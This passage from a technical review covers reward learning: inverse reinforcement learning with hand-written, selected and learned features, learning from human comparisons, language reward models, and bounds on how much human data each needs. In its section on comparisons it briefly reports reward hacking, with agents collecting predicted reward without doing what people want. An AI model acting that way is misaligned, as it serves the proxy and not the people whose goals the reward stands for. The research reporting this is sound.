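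In the maximum entropy model, the size of the weights mixes how much people care with how consistently they act. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues therefore fix the length of w at 1 and estimate the size separately, as a confidence β:

P(path) ∝ e^(β w · φ(path)).

The person appears to choose at random when β = 0 and perfectly when β is very large. If β is low for every possible w, the feature set is suspect.

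Suppose the cup user goes around the laptop every time, and the robot's only feature is movement. The three available paths are 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 metres long, and the user always takes the middle one. The best fit is a negative weight with β at about 0.58, which gives the user's path a probability of 35%, barely above the 33% of a random choice. Once the designer adds closeness to the laptop as a feature, some weights make this path the best of the three. β can then rise without limit, and the predicted probability of the path approaches 100%.

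In the first experiment, twelve people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop.

| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
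| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop for some demonstrations, low for others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all twelve together |

The second experiment used corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Here the estimate of β depends on effort. The robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is efficient. If someone mostly pushes sideways, the cup may also come down a little, but a much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so β is low. The robot then adjusts its weights by

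new w = old w + α p (φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)),

where α is a step size and p is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. Standard methods set p to 1 and learn from everything.

Twelve participants corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious update brought its path significantly closer to the intended one than the standard update did. When it had the feature, the two updates performed alike. Participants also reported undoing fewer unwanted changes with the cautious update. This is good evidence that the test prevents harmful learning in a simple task, but the researchers showed participants which path to teach, so the study did not cover people's own preferences. The method also cannot teach the robot to keep the cup upright if it has no feature for tilt.

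A cruder safeguard is to update only the feature that changed most. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reports that this reduced unintended learning in earlier work. It would not help with a missing feature, because one of the known features always changes most and would still be updated.

### A missing feature or a clumsy person

Low confidence can come from a badly defined feature as well as a missing one. In the table experiment, the robot had the right feature, but its formula added up the distance from the table over the whole path. By that formula, the best demonstration drops the cup to the table at once and then slides it along, but people lowered it gradually. Their demonstrations looked clumsy because the designer's definition of "close to the table" differed from theirs. The third case listed in the table is the opposite failure. Some paths that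 kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot attributed them to the wrong feature with high confidence.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. A larger feature set makes detection harder, since some combination of weights will explain almost any single demonstration. More varied data helps, because a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of it. Repetition can also help, since a clumsy person misses in different directions while the cup user makes the same "mistake" every time. But Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, point out that a robot working alongside someone may have to decide after only a few observations, and they recommend better models of human error.

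A related confusion arises even when no feature is missing. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) apply their attention factor to demonstrations, with a separate β for each feature. Only the product of β and the weight affects the predicted behaviour, so a person who doesn't care about the laptop looks the same as one who wasn't paying attention to it. Their robot computes how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with the variation for simulated users who do or don't optimize that feature. If a feature varies widely, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain about it and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. The robot recovered rewards better with these targeted requests than with random ones, both in simulation and with a real arm. But it can only ask about features on its list. To add another feature, the person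 has to demonstrate it or, as in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), describe it in words.

### Too many features

A designer might respond by including every feature that could matter. In principle, this is safer than leaving one out, because enough varied data will bring a superfluous feature's weight to zero, its correct value, whereas no amount of data makes up for a missing feature.

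The price is partly in demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. One of their test grids had 64 regions with a feature for each, and on average only about six regions carried a reward. With δ at 5%, going from 6 features to 64 raises this bound about fifteenfold. In the experiment, the algorithm did learn from fewer demonstrations when the researchers told it which features mattered.

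Superfluous features can also pick up accidental patterns. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) use every state variable and every product of two such variables as candidate features. They estimate how probable each demonstrated path is from how densely the demonstrations cover its states. Under the maximum entropy model, the logarithm of this probability is a weighted sum of the path's features plus a constant, so the method keeps the features that best predict the logarithm and learns weights only for those. The table gives average scores on three standard control tasks, where higher is better.

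| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected automatically | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Training on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The extra features did serious harm only in CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Baimukashev and colleagues suspect that noise or spurious correlations were responsible but did not test this. The hand-picked features failed in two of the three tasks, even though the researchers had refined them by trial and error, so leaving out useful features did at least as much harm as including unnecessary ones. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) also found that extra features did little harm. Its method scored −131.8 with two redundant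 features and −130.9 with five, and beat its baseline both times.

Feature selection can also make mistakes. The method of Baimukashev and colleagues scores candidates one at a time, so it can keep two near-copies of the same feature and discard one that matters only in combination with others. Merker and colleagues instead ask a language model which features are likely to matter for the task, partly to avoid asking people irrelevant questions. If any method deletes a feature by mistake, the reward is again missing a feature it needs. To avoid this, Hwang and colleagues keep the inputs that a language model marks as irrelevant. They add random noise to each marked input during training and penalize any resulting change in the reward, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can still override the language model's judgment.

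## Learning the features together with the reward

Feature selection can only keep or drop features already on the list, but a reward may depend on a combination that no single feature captures, such as tilt near the laptop. Adding combinations by hand soon becomes impractical, since 30 features make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Researchers therefore looked for algorithms that find the useful combinations, and later for algorithms that need no list at all.

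### Building features from simpler ones

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a large collection of component features. These are simple tests, such as whether a car is in the middle lane. Their algorithm, FIRL, joins the relevant ones into logical conjunctions ("in the right lane and faster than traffic") by alternating two steps:

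1. Find a reward for every state under which the demonstrated actions are optimal, keeping it as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
2. Fit a regression tree to this reward, with component features as the tests at its branches. Each leaf of the tree becomes a new feature.

Each leaf is a conjunction of test results, because a state reaches it only with a particular result on every test along the path. In the cup example, a tree that tests first for closeness to the laptop and then for tilt has a leaf for "close and tilted", with a reward of its own. Components that don't help to explain the reward never enter the tree.

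The table compares FIRL with other methods on a simulated highway, for a "lawful" driver who likes to drive fast, but not in the right lane. Maximum margin planning is another method that learns a linear reward, and its boosted version adds features by training classifiers on the existing ones.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
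|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Boosted version | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Boosted version, given one relevant feature at the start | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random actions | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

The boosted version also builds features, yet it did no better than the linear method it extends. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant features, which it cannot discard. When they started it from a single relevant speed feature, it matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right lane, the one thing the expert avoids. Its error rate was only about one percentage point higher than FIRL's, so error rate is a poor test of whether a method has found the right features.

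### Rewards that depend on several features at once

FIRL assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. A year later, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dropped this assumption and used the maximum entropy model of behaviour instead. They also replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a method that estimates a function at a new point from its values at similar points. The similarity of two states with feature lists x and x′ is

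k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

where β sets the overall scale and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. Take β = 1 and two moments that differ only in laptop closeness, 0.3 and 0.1. With a relevance of 50 their similarity is e^−1, or about 0.37, and their rewards can differ a good deal. With a relevance of 0 their similarity is 1, which forces the rewards to be equal.

The algorithm learns each feature's relevance together with the rewards at a limited set of points, usually the states in the demonstrations and some random ones. It computes all other rewards from these. Its objective adds the log-probability of the demonstrations to a term that favours simple reward functions. The designer still supplies the features, but they can now interact in almost any way.

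The researchers designed a test for this purpose called Objectworld, a grid of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects scattered over it. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of colour 1 and within two cells of colour 2, negative near colour 1 alone, and zero everywhere else. Being near colour 2 raises the reward near colour 1 and makes no difference elsewhere. A weighted sum of the two "near" features cannot express this, just as it could not penalize tilt only near the laptop. The Gaussian process learned rewards from 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, and these rewards led to behaviour as good as the true reward would produce. It did as well when the number of colours rose to twelve, ten of them irrelevant. Linear maximum entropy improved with more demonstrations but still did worse than the Gaussian process.

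In a highway task, the driver had to go as fast as possible but slow down near police vehicles. With distances sorted into bands, the Gaussian process was only slightly better than earlier methods on the road it was trained on, but much better on new roads. The earlier methods had found rewards that fitted one road without depending on the right features. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They expect linear maximum entropy to do about as well as the Gaussian process when the designer already has the right features.

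A Gaussian process doesn't produce a list of features that anyone can read. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to conjunctions in 2013, this time with a probabilistic model of the demonstrator. In their version of Objectworld, the true reward is +1 near both colours and −2 near colour 1 alone. Their method found four features:

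| Learned feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
| Near colour 1 and not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and within nine cells of colour 3 | −7.29 |
| Not within nine cells of colour 3 | 0.51 |

FIRL needed 21 features for the same problem, because each state falls into exactly one leaf of its tree and so has only one feature. The first two rows of the table are correct. The other two involve colour 3, which doesn't affect the true reward, and they make cells near colour 1 alone look much worse when an object of colour 3 is nearby (−18.8 instead of −11.0). Anyone who reads the table can spot this mistake and delete those two rows.

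### A neural network inside maximum entropy

Conjunctions and Gaussian processes both start from features that someone supplied. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward with a neural network, which can also work from raw input. The change to the algorithm is small. If θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, the gradient becomes

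gradient = Σ over states s of (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ.

The term in brackets is the difference between how often the demonstrator was in a state and how often the current model predicts the demonstrator would be there. The last factor, ∂r(s)/∂w, is the effect of each network weight on the reward of that state. Backpropagation, the standard training method for networks, computes this factor. For a linear reward, ∂r(s)/∂w is φ(s), and the formula reduces to the difference in feature totals that Ziebart and colleagues use.

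The user in the earlier example carried the cup over the laptop in one run out of ten, while a model without preferences would do so in one out of three. For a position that only this path crosses, the bracket is 0.10 − 0.33 = −0.23, so training adjusts the whole network to lower the reward there. Because θ also determines the rewards of other positions, those change too. The network thus learns to treat some states as alike, though no one specified in what respect.

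Wulfmeier and colleagues made a harder test than Objectworld. In Binaryworld, every cell is randomly red or blue, and a state's nine features are the colours of the cell and its eight neighbours. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. No single cell's colour matters much, so if both colours are equally common, the closest linear reward accounts for only about 5.5% of the variation in the true reward. This linear reward is highest where all nine cells are red, but the true reward there is 0.

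Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, explain why Binaryworld is also difficult for a Gaussian process. Turning one cell blue can change the reward from +1 to −1, while two patterns that differ in eight of their nine cells can have the same reward, so similar features don't reliably mean similar rewards. Conjunctions can describe the reward only by listing patterns one by one, and there are 2^9 = 512 patterns. The network reconstructed the reward map with high accuracy from 128 demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. The Gaussian process got some familiar patterns right but was inaccurate on patterns it had not seen.

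Jin and colleagues solved the same problem by adding a second Gaussian process that transforms the features before the first computes the reward from them. When they plotted the states by their original features, states with different rewards were thoroughly mixed. In the transformed features, states with equal rewards clustered together, apart from the others. The two-layer method also did significantly better than the one-layer method on new maps.

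On Objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to perform equally well, and irrelevant colours hurt its performance slightly more. Wulfmeier and colleagues also gave a deeper network only the raw map, which records what is in each cell but no distances. This network had to learn spatial features itself, and with still more demonstrations it came close to the results of the network that was given features. It could not have done better, because the researchers had calculated the true reward from exactly those features. No such perfect list exists for real camera images, so learned features can help more there.

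### Estimating the sum over paths

The network of Wulfmeier and colleagues still needs a full solution of the task after every update, and for that the programmer must know how each action changes the world. For a robot arm that pours almonds into a cup, nobody has such a model. The arm's possible paths also form a continuum, so no one can calculate Z, the sum of e^reward over all paths by which the maximum entropy model divides. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from M sampled paths:

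Z ≈ (1/M) Σ e^r(path) / q(path),

where q is the probability that the sampling procedure produces that path. Dividing by q corrects for uneven sampling: a path that turns up twice as often counts half as much each time. (Finn and colleagues work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.)

The estimate is poor unless the samples include paths with high rewards, and a randomly moving arm will hardly ever pour anything. The method therefore improves the sampling while it learns the reward:

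1. Run the robot's current policy a few times and add the runs to the samples.
2. Update the reward network so that the demonstrations become more probable relative to the samples.
3. Improve the policy slightly under the new reward and return to step 1.

A flexible network can fit a few dozen demonstrations with too many different rewards, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One penalizes rewards that change abruptly along a path, and the other penalizes rewards that fail to rise steadily as a demonstration approaches its goal. Both encode a designer's beliefs about the task, though much more generally than a hand-written feature does.

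Between 25 and 30 demonstrations were enough to teach a real robot to slide a plate gently into a dish rack. The robot succeeded every time, while an earlier sampling method never did. When the researchers tried a hand-written cost for this task, the robot cracked a plate. In the pouring task, the robot succeeded in 84.7% of attempts when the cost was a neural network, and in none when it was a simpler sum of squared combinations of the raw inputs. The pouring result is the clearest case of a physical task that needed a learned nonlinear reward, but it covers only one task and two positions of the target cup.

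Two details weaken the result. When the researchers used the finished reward to train a new policy for a new cup position, success fell to 34%. The 84.7% came from continuing to learn the reward at the new position. The learned reward was valid mainly near the demonstrations, so it was not the transferable definition of the task that Abbeel and Ng had hoped for. The robot also located the cup using visual features that a separate network had learned beforehand by compressing and reconstructing camera images. An attempt to learn the reward directly from pixels failed because the demonstrations didn't provide enough information to determine it.

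### Learning from comparisons with a network

Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged simulated robot, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained reward networks on such judgments. Three processes run at the same time:

- The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
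- The system picks pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour. A person marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
- Training fits the reward network to all comparisons collected so far.

The loss is the Bradley-Terry penalty described earlier, with the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption changes a predicted preference of 89% to 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.05, or about 85%, and prevents any single mistaken answer from producing an enormous penalty. They train three networks, average their rescaled outputs, and ask the person about the pairs of clips on which the networks disagree most. Choosing questions this way made results worse in some tasks.

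| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Usually close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most; better than training on the true reward in the racing game Enduro; never past the first level in Qbert |
| Backflips with a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg with a two-legged robot | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
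| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Learned for much of the game, with confusion when the background changed |

For Atari, the network took the four most recent screen frames as input, with no hand-written features. Earlier work on learning from comparisons had mostly assumed a reward that was linear in hand-coded features. The eight robotics tasks don't show that learned features were necessary, since their true rewards are simple formulas in positions and speeds. The backflip is better evidence because the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for it.

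What such a network learns depends on which behaviour people have compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the network captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training corrects this, because the comparisons then cover the new situations the policy reaches. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added demonstrations to the comparisons. Their agents beat plain imitation in seven of nine games, but the researchers still found cases of reward hacking, where an agent collects predicted reward without doing what people want.

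### Language reward models

Reward models for language systems still use this loss, but they rarely learn their features from nothing. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, call the standard type discriminative: a base language model with a small output layer, the scalar layer, which computes w · h_last + b as described earlier. The model produces h_last in two steps:

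1. A tokenizer cuts the prompt and the answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a whole number as its ID. The language model's first layer then replaces each ID with a learned list of numbers.
2. The encoder, a pretrained language model, recalculates these lists layer by layer. At each layer a token's list takes in information from the tokens before it, so the list at the final token, h_last, can depend on the whole text.

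Training runs both answers of a comparison through the same network. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the answer the person chose. The gradient of −log p then asks for these changes:

- in the weights w: (1 − p)(h_chosen − h_rejected);
- in h_chosen: (1 − p)w, and in h_rejected the same with a minus sign.

Because of the factor 1 − p, a surprising choice changes the model more than an expected one. The change in w is the same as for a linear reward with hand-written features. Backpropagation also updates the encoder, so the features change to suit the reward, whereas a hand-written feature such as the tilt of a cup is fixed by its formula. If the encoder is frozen, only w changes.

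The "features" of such a model are therefore the numbers in h_last. They start out as whatever was useful for predicting text, and training on comparisons then changes them. A single entry need not mean anything by itself. Suppose the reward is h₁ + h₂. Another network could store h₁ + h₂ as its first entry and h₁ − h₂ as its second, and then compute the same reward for each answer from the first entry alone, so it is arbitrary whether this reward depends on one feature or two. Researchers who look for a concept such as politeness in an embedding usually look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of entries, rather than a single entry.

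Many current systems use variations on this design. Some reward models give several scores instead of one, and some score each step of a solution, not just the final answer. Language models now supply many of the preference labels that human raters once supplied. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the answers and writes a verdict, without a separate scalar layer. Some systems use the probability of the word that names the better answer as the score. In an ordinary language model, the log-odds between two such words are again a weighted sum of the last embedding's entries, with weights that the model learned for predicting those words.

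A third family, which includes direct preference optimization (DPO), trains no separate reward model. It defines the reward of an answer through the probability that the system gives to producing it:

r = β log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model),

where β is a constant. Fitting this to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss trains the policy directly, so the features behind the reward are the same ones that the system uses to write. Zhong and colleagues report that these implicit rewards generally judge answers less well than explicitly trained reward models.

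## How much human data each choice needs

With learned features, the designer doesn't have to write formulas, but the human data must determine the features as well as their weights. Most mathematical guarantees cover only the easier case, where the features are fixed.

### The worst case for demonstrations

Recall the number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng prove sufficient for k features, an allowed loss of ε and a failure chance of δ:

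m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The proof goes as follows:

1. Each demonstration is a noisy measurement of the expert's feature expectations. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the average over m demonstrations is far off.
2. All k averages have to be accurate at once. Adding up k small chances of failure gives the factor log(2k/δ).
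3. Errors in different features can combine. If each of the k averages is off by τ, the whole list is off by τ√k, so each average must be √k times more accurate. An average becomes more accurate only with the square root of the number of measurements, so this step multiplies m by k.

With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and about 100,000 for 64. The theorem limits rewards to 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than 10, and ε is a tenth of that.

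A user doesn't need to carry a cup across a desk 12,000 times. Hoeffding's inequality allows for demonstrations that vary as much as the features permit, but if a user always takes the same path, one run is enough to measure the feature totals. The third step is also pessimistic. Abbeel and Ng assume that the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the error in value can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. A learner that matched features by the largest single gap, instead of by distance, would need 1/k as many demonstrations, or about 1,200 for 10 features and 1,600 for 64. Most of the growth in demonstrations with k therefore comes from how this algorithm measures a mismatch.

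### What happened in the gridworld

Abbeel and Ng's experiment needed far fewer demonstrations than their theorem requires. It used the 128-by-128 grid described earlier, with one feature for each of its 64 regions, and 30% of the agent's moves went in a random direction. They set γ to 0.99, but the formula depends on ε only through ε(1 − γ), so it again gives about 100,000 demonstrations for an error of a tenth of the maximum value.

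"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" plots performance against the number of demonstrations, from 1 to 100,000, for a learner with all 64 features and for one with only the handful that carried a reward. Both learners approach the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, and the one with fewer features gets there sooner. Three other methods copied the expert's actions without learning a reward. One repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and moved randomly elsewhere, so it needed a great many demonstrations on a grid of 16,384 cells. The other two learned a single rule for each region, which was too coarse for them ever to match the expert.

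The scores slightly overstate performance, since Abbeel and Ng counted the best policy their loop returned, as judged by the true reward. But the driving test also needed very little data. For its fifteen features, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations at the same accuracy, whereas the researchers used one two-minute drive per style. Each drive contained 1,200 time steps, so it measured the common features many times.

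### How many comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the matching result for comparisons. If the true reward is linear in d fixed features and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the weights fitted to n comparisons satisfy

error ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

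where C is a constant. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons. With δ at 5%, keeping it the same takes about 11 times as many comparisons for 64 features as for 3, and about 340 times as many for an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The result applies to hand-written features and to a frozen network with a trainable last layer. It doesn't cover a network whose features change during training.

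The number of adjustable parameters is a much worse guide to how much human data is needed than the number of features. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) also finds that, for a given collection of items, the sufficient number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of features. But it cites a network with 5.9 million parameters that learned from comparisons among only 80 images and scored 0.92 on new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

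The error in the formula is the root-mean-square difference between the learned and true gaps in reward, computed only over the recorded comparisons. If the two paths in every recorded pair have the same tilt, the weight on tilt can be completely wrong without adding to this error.

The restriction matters once a machine optimizes the reward. An option that rarely appears in the comparisons can get too high a score by chance, and an optimizer will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which choosing the highest-scoring option loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons people make. To fix this, they use a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the scores of options that the data barely cover. The loss then shrinks at the same rate as the error above, provided the data cover the good options reasonably well.

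### Which comparisons

Two people who each make a thousand comparisons can therefore provide very different amounts of information. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trace the difference to two quantities. One is the margin of a pair, which is the gap between its true rewards. A learned reward ranks a pair correctly whenever its error on the gap is smaller than the gap. In the cup example, the path around the laptop beats the path over it by 2.1, so an error of 1 doesn't change the ranking. The same error could reverse the ranking of two paths that differ by 0.1.

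Connectivity is a matter of which pairs people compare. It is low if two candidate rewards can agree on nearly all the compared pairs and still disagree on the pairs that matter later. For a linear reward it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features, which measures variation in the direction where the compared options differ least. If the compared paths hardly differ in tilt, that direction is tilt. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in one guarantee:

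accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least t) − D × complexity / (t² × connectivity).

It holds for every positive t. D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the reward and shrinks with more comparisons. Learning a more flexible reward therefore takes more data, as does learning from badly chosen pairs.

One experiment on real data used linear rewards trained on frozen embeddings from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 10,000 comparisons from each of four public collections. Every reward was tested on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had labelled.

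| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by eight percentage points across the rows, even though every row used the same representation and number of labels. The first two collections concentrate on safety and so cover the general test questions poorly. But the comparison includes only four collections, and the best result predictably came from training and testing on the same kind of data. HH-RLHF also has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF, but training on it did not give higher accuracy.

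A common way to build preference data is to generate N answers, pick the best and pair it with one of the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that a larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because nearly every comparison then involves one of the very best answers. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

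This apparent fourfold saving in labels depends on what counts as a label. Pukdee and colleagues count finding the best of N answers as log₂ N comparisons, which is four for N = 16. But four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament among 16 answers, which takes 15 comparisons. Someone who judges two answers at a time would make about 31,000 comparisons instead of 8,192. A reward model picked the best answers in the experiment. With people, the saving is real only if they can pick out the best of 16 at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

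### Features taught one at a time

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues directly compared good features with a network that has to find its own, a comparison none of these guarantees covers. In their method, a person moves the robot's arm from where a feature is strongest to where it is absent, and a small network learns a value that falls steadily along the way. The robot then needs only a few demonstrations or corrections to learn how to weigh the features. The baseline was deep maximum entropy IRL, trained on demonstrations alone.

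The researchers tried to give the baseline a data advantage. To learn a reward with three features from scratch, the baseline received 30 demonstrations containing about 1,900 recorded states. The taught-feature method received ten movements per feature and three demonstrations, about 1,100 states in all. In a second setting, the robot already had all but one of the features, and the baseline could use those too.

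The experiments measured how far each learned reward was from the true one at 10,000 positions of the arm, many far from the training data. An expert first taught the features on the real arm. Twelve novices then taught them in a simulator, with ten movements per feature. The F value in the table compares the effect of the method with the remaining variation, and would be around 1 if the method made no difference.

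| Who taught the features | What the robot had to learn | Result | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | One missing feature | Taught features closer to the true reward with any amount of data | 335.5 (p < 0.0001) |
| Novices | One missing feature | Taught features still closer | 41.2 (p < 0.0001) |
| Expert | The whole reward, with one to three features | Taught features closer overall; the baseline also did well when only height above the table mattered | 148.8 (p < 0.0001) |
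| Novices | The whole reward, with one to three features | No reliable difference | Not significant |

When one feature was missing, the error with taught features fell steadily as the expert added data, but the baseline's error showed no steady decline over its ten demonstrations. The baseline's results also depended much more on which demonstrations it received. The robot learned simple features, such as height above the table, from only about four movements. A feature for staying out of the space between two objects needed many more, and the robot still learned only its general shape.

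The last row of the table is the important exception. Used one at a time, the novices' features were far better than random and not significantly worse than the expert's. When three were used together, their combined noise cancelled the advantage over the baseline. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because they had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse while the baseline learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real one. But the whole experiment also favoured taught features, because the researchers built each true reward as a weighted sum of the same features they then taught. All the novices had technical backgrounds. They taught features that the researchers had described to them, so it is still unclear whether users can teach features of their own.

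### Aligning an image representation first

Few people can write a feature formula in terms of the many thousands of pixel values in a camera image. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses human judgments to learn the representation but not the reward. The method starts with an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trains only its last layer, which outputs 32 numbers.

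A person ranks three videos of the robot at work. Training then moves the embedding of the best video closer to the embedding of the second best than to that of the worst. To compute a reward, the system pairs the frames of the robot's video with those of a successful demonstration so that the total distance between paired frames in the embedding is as small as possible, a calculation called optimal transport. The smaller this distance, the higher the reward.

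In the main test, a simulated arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one after the other. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the study and reported how success depended on the number of rankings.

| Method | Rankings | Approximate success |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | – | 70% |
| Aligned representation | 150 | 70% |
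| Aligned representation | 100 | 65% |
| Aligned representation | 50 | 58% |
| Aligned representation | 25 | 45% |
| Network that predicts the reward directly | 150 | 10% at most |

With 300 rankings, the direct method improved slightly but stayed well behind. It had learned to attend to the robot's own arm and the background. It was competitive, however, in a simpler two-dimensional simulation.

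The comparison with direct prediction is imperfect because the aligned method also used ten expert demonstrations, which the direct method did not have, and a program supplied the rankings by consulting the true reward. Other image networks in the same study are a better control, since they used the same demonstrations and the same matching of frames but were trained without the rankings. None of them got much beyond 10% either, including one trained on 500 demonstrations of the task. Across both tasks with this arm, their rewards correlated with the true reward at between −0.17 and 0.19, compared with about 0.6 for the aligned representation and 0.38 and 0.26 for direct prediction.

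Tian, Wu and colleagues found that collecting 200 rankings for one task on a real robot took about a day. They trained the representation on 20 human rankings and generated many more automatically with the resulting reward. They used these to adjust existing policies for three tasks, including picking up a bag of crisps by its edges without crushing the contents. They report needing a fifth of the human preference data.

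### Fewer numbers, better numbers, borrowed data

The claim that structured representations need less data can mean several things, which these experiments help distinguish. Both learners in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld had all the relevant features, so the gap between their curves shows only the effect of extra dimensions. That effect was small, since both learners needed only a few demonstrations.

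A reward with few inputs is of little use if they are the wrong ones. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues also tried a linear reward on randomly generated features. It had few weights to learn but did consistently worse than the deep baseline. Similarly, a reward using only the novices' three noisy features had no reliable advantage over a network with 27 inputs.

Reusing existing data can also reduce the amount of new human data needed. The image network in the 2023 study was already trained on ImageNet, so the 150 rankings had to train only one layer. But the direct method started from the same network and failed, so pretraining alone can't explain why the aligned method succeeded. Human rankings collected for one robot can also be reused for another. Tian, Xu and colleagues trained a representation on videos of one robot arm and used it to compute rewards for a different model of arm. The second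 arm did about as well as it did with its true reward, while the other methods hardly ever succeeded. In the two-dimensional simulation, success rose from about 60% to 80% when a larger pusher, better suited to the task, used a representation learned from a small one.

Language systems reuse data collected for other purposes on a far larger scale. With simple probes on a pretrained model, a new reward can need very little additional training, although some preference data may go toward offsetting the model's existing biases. Someone still had to collect the reused data, and it spares a new project that work only if the original purpose was close enough to the new one.

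### The designer's hours

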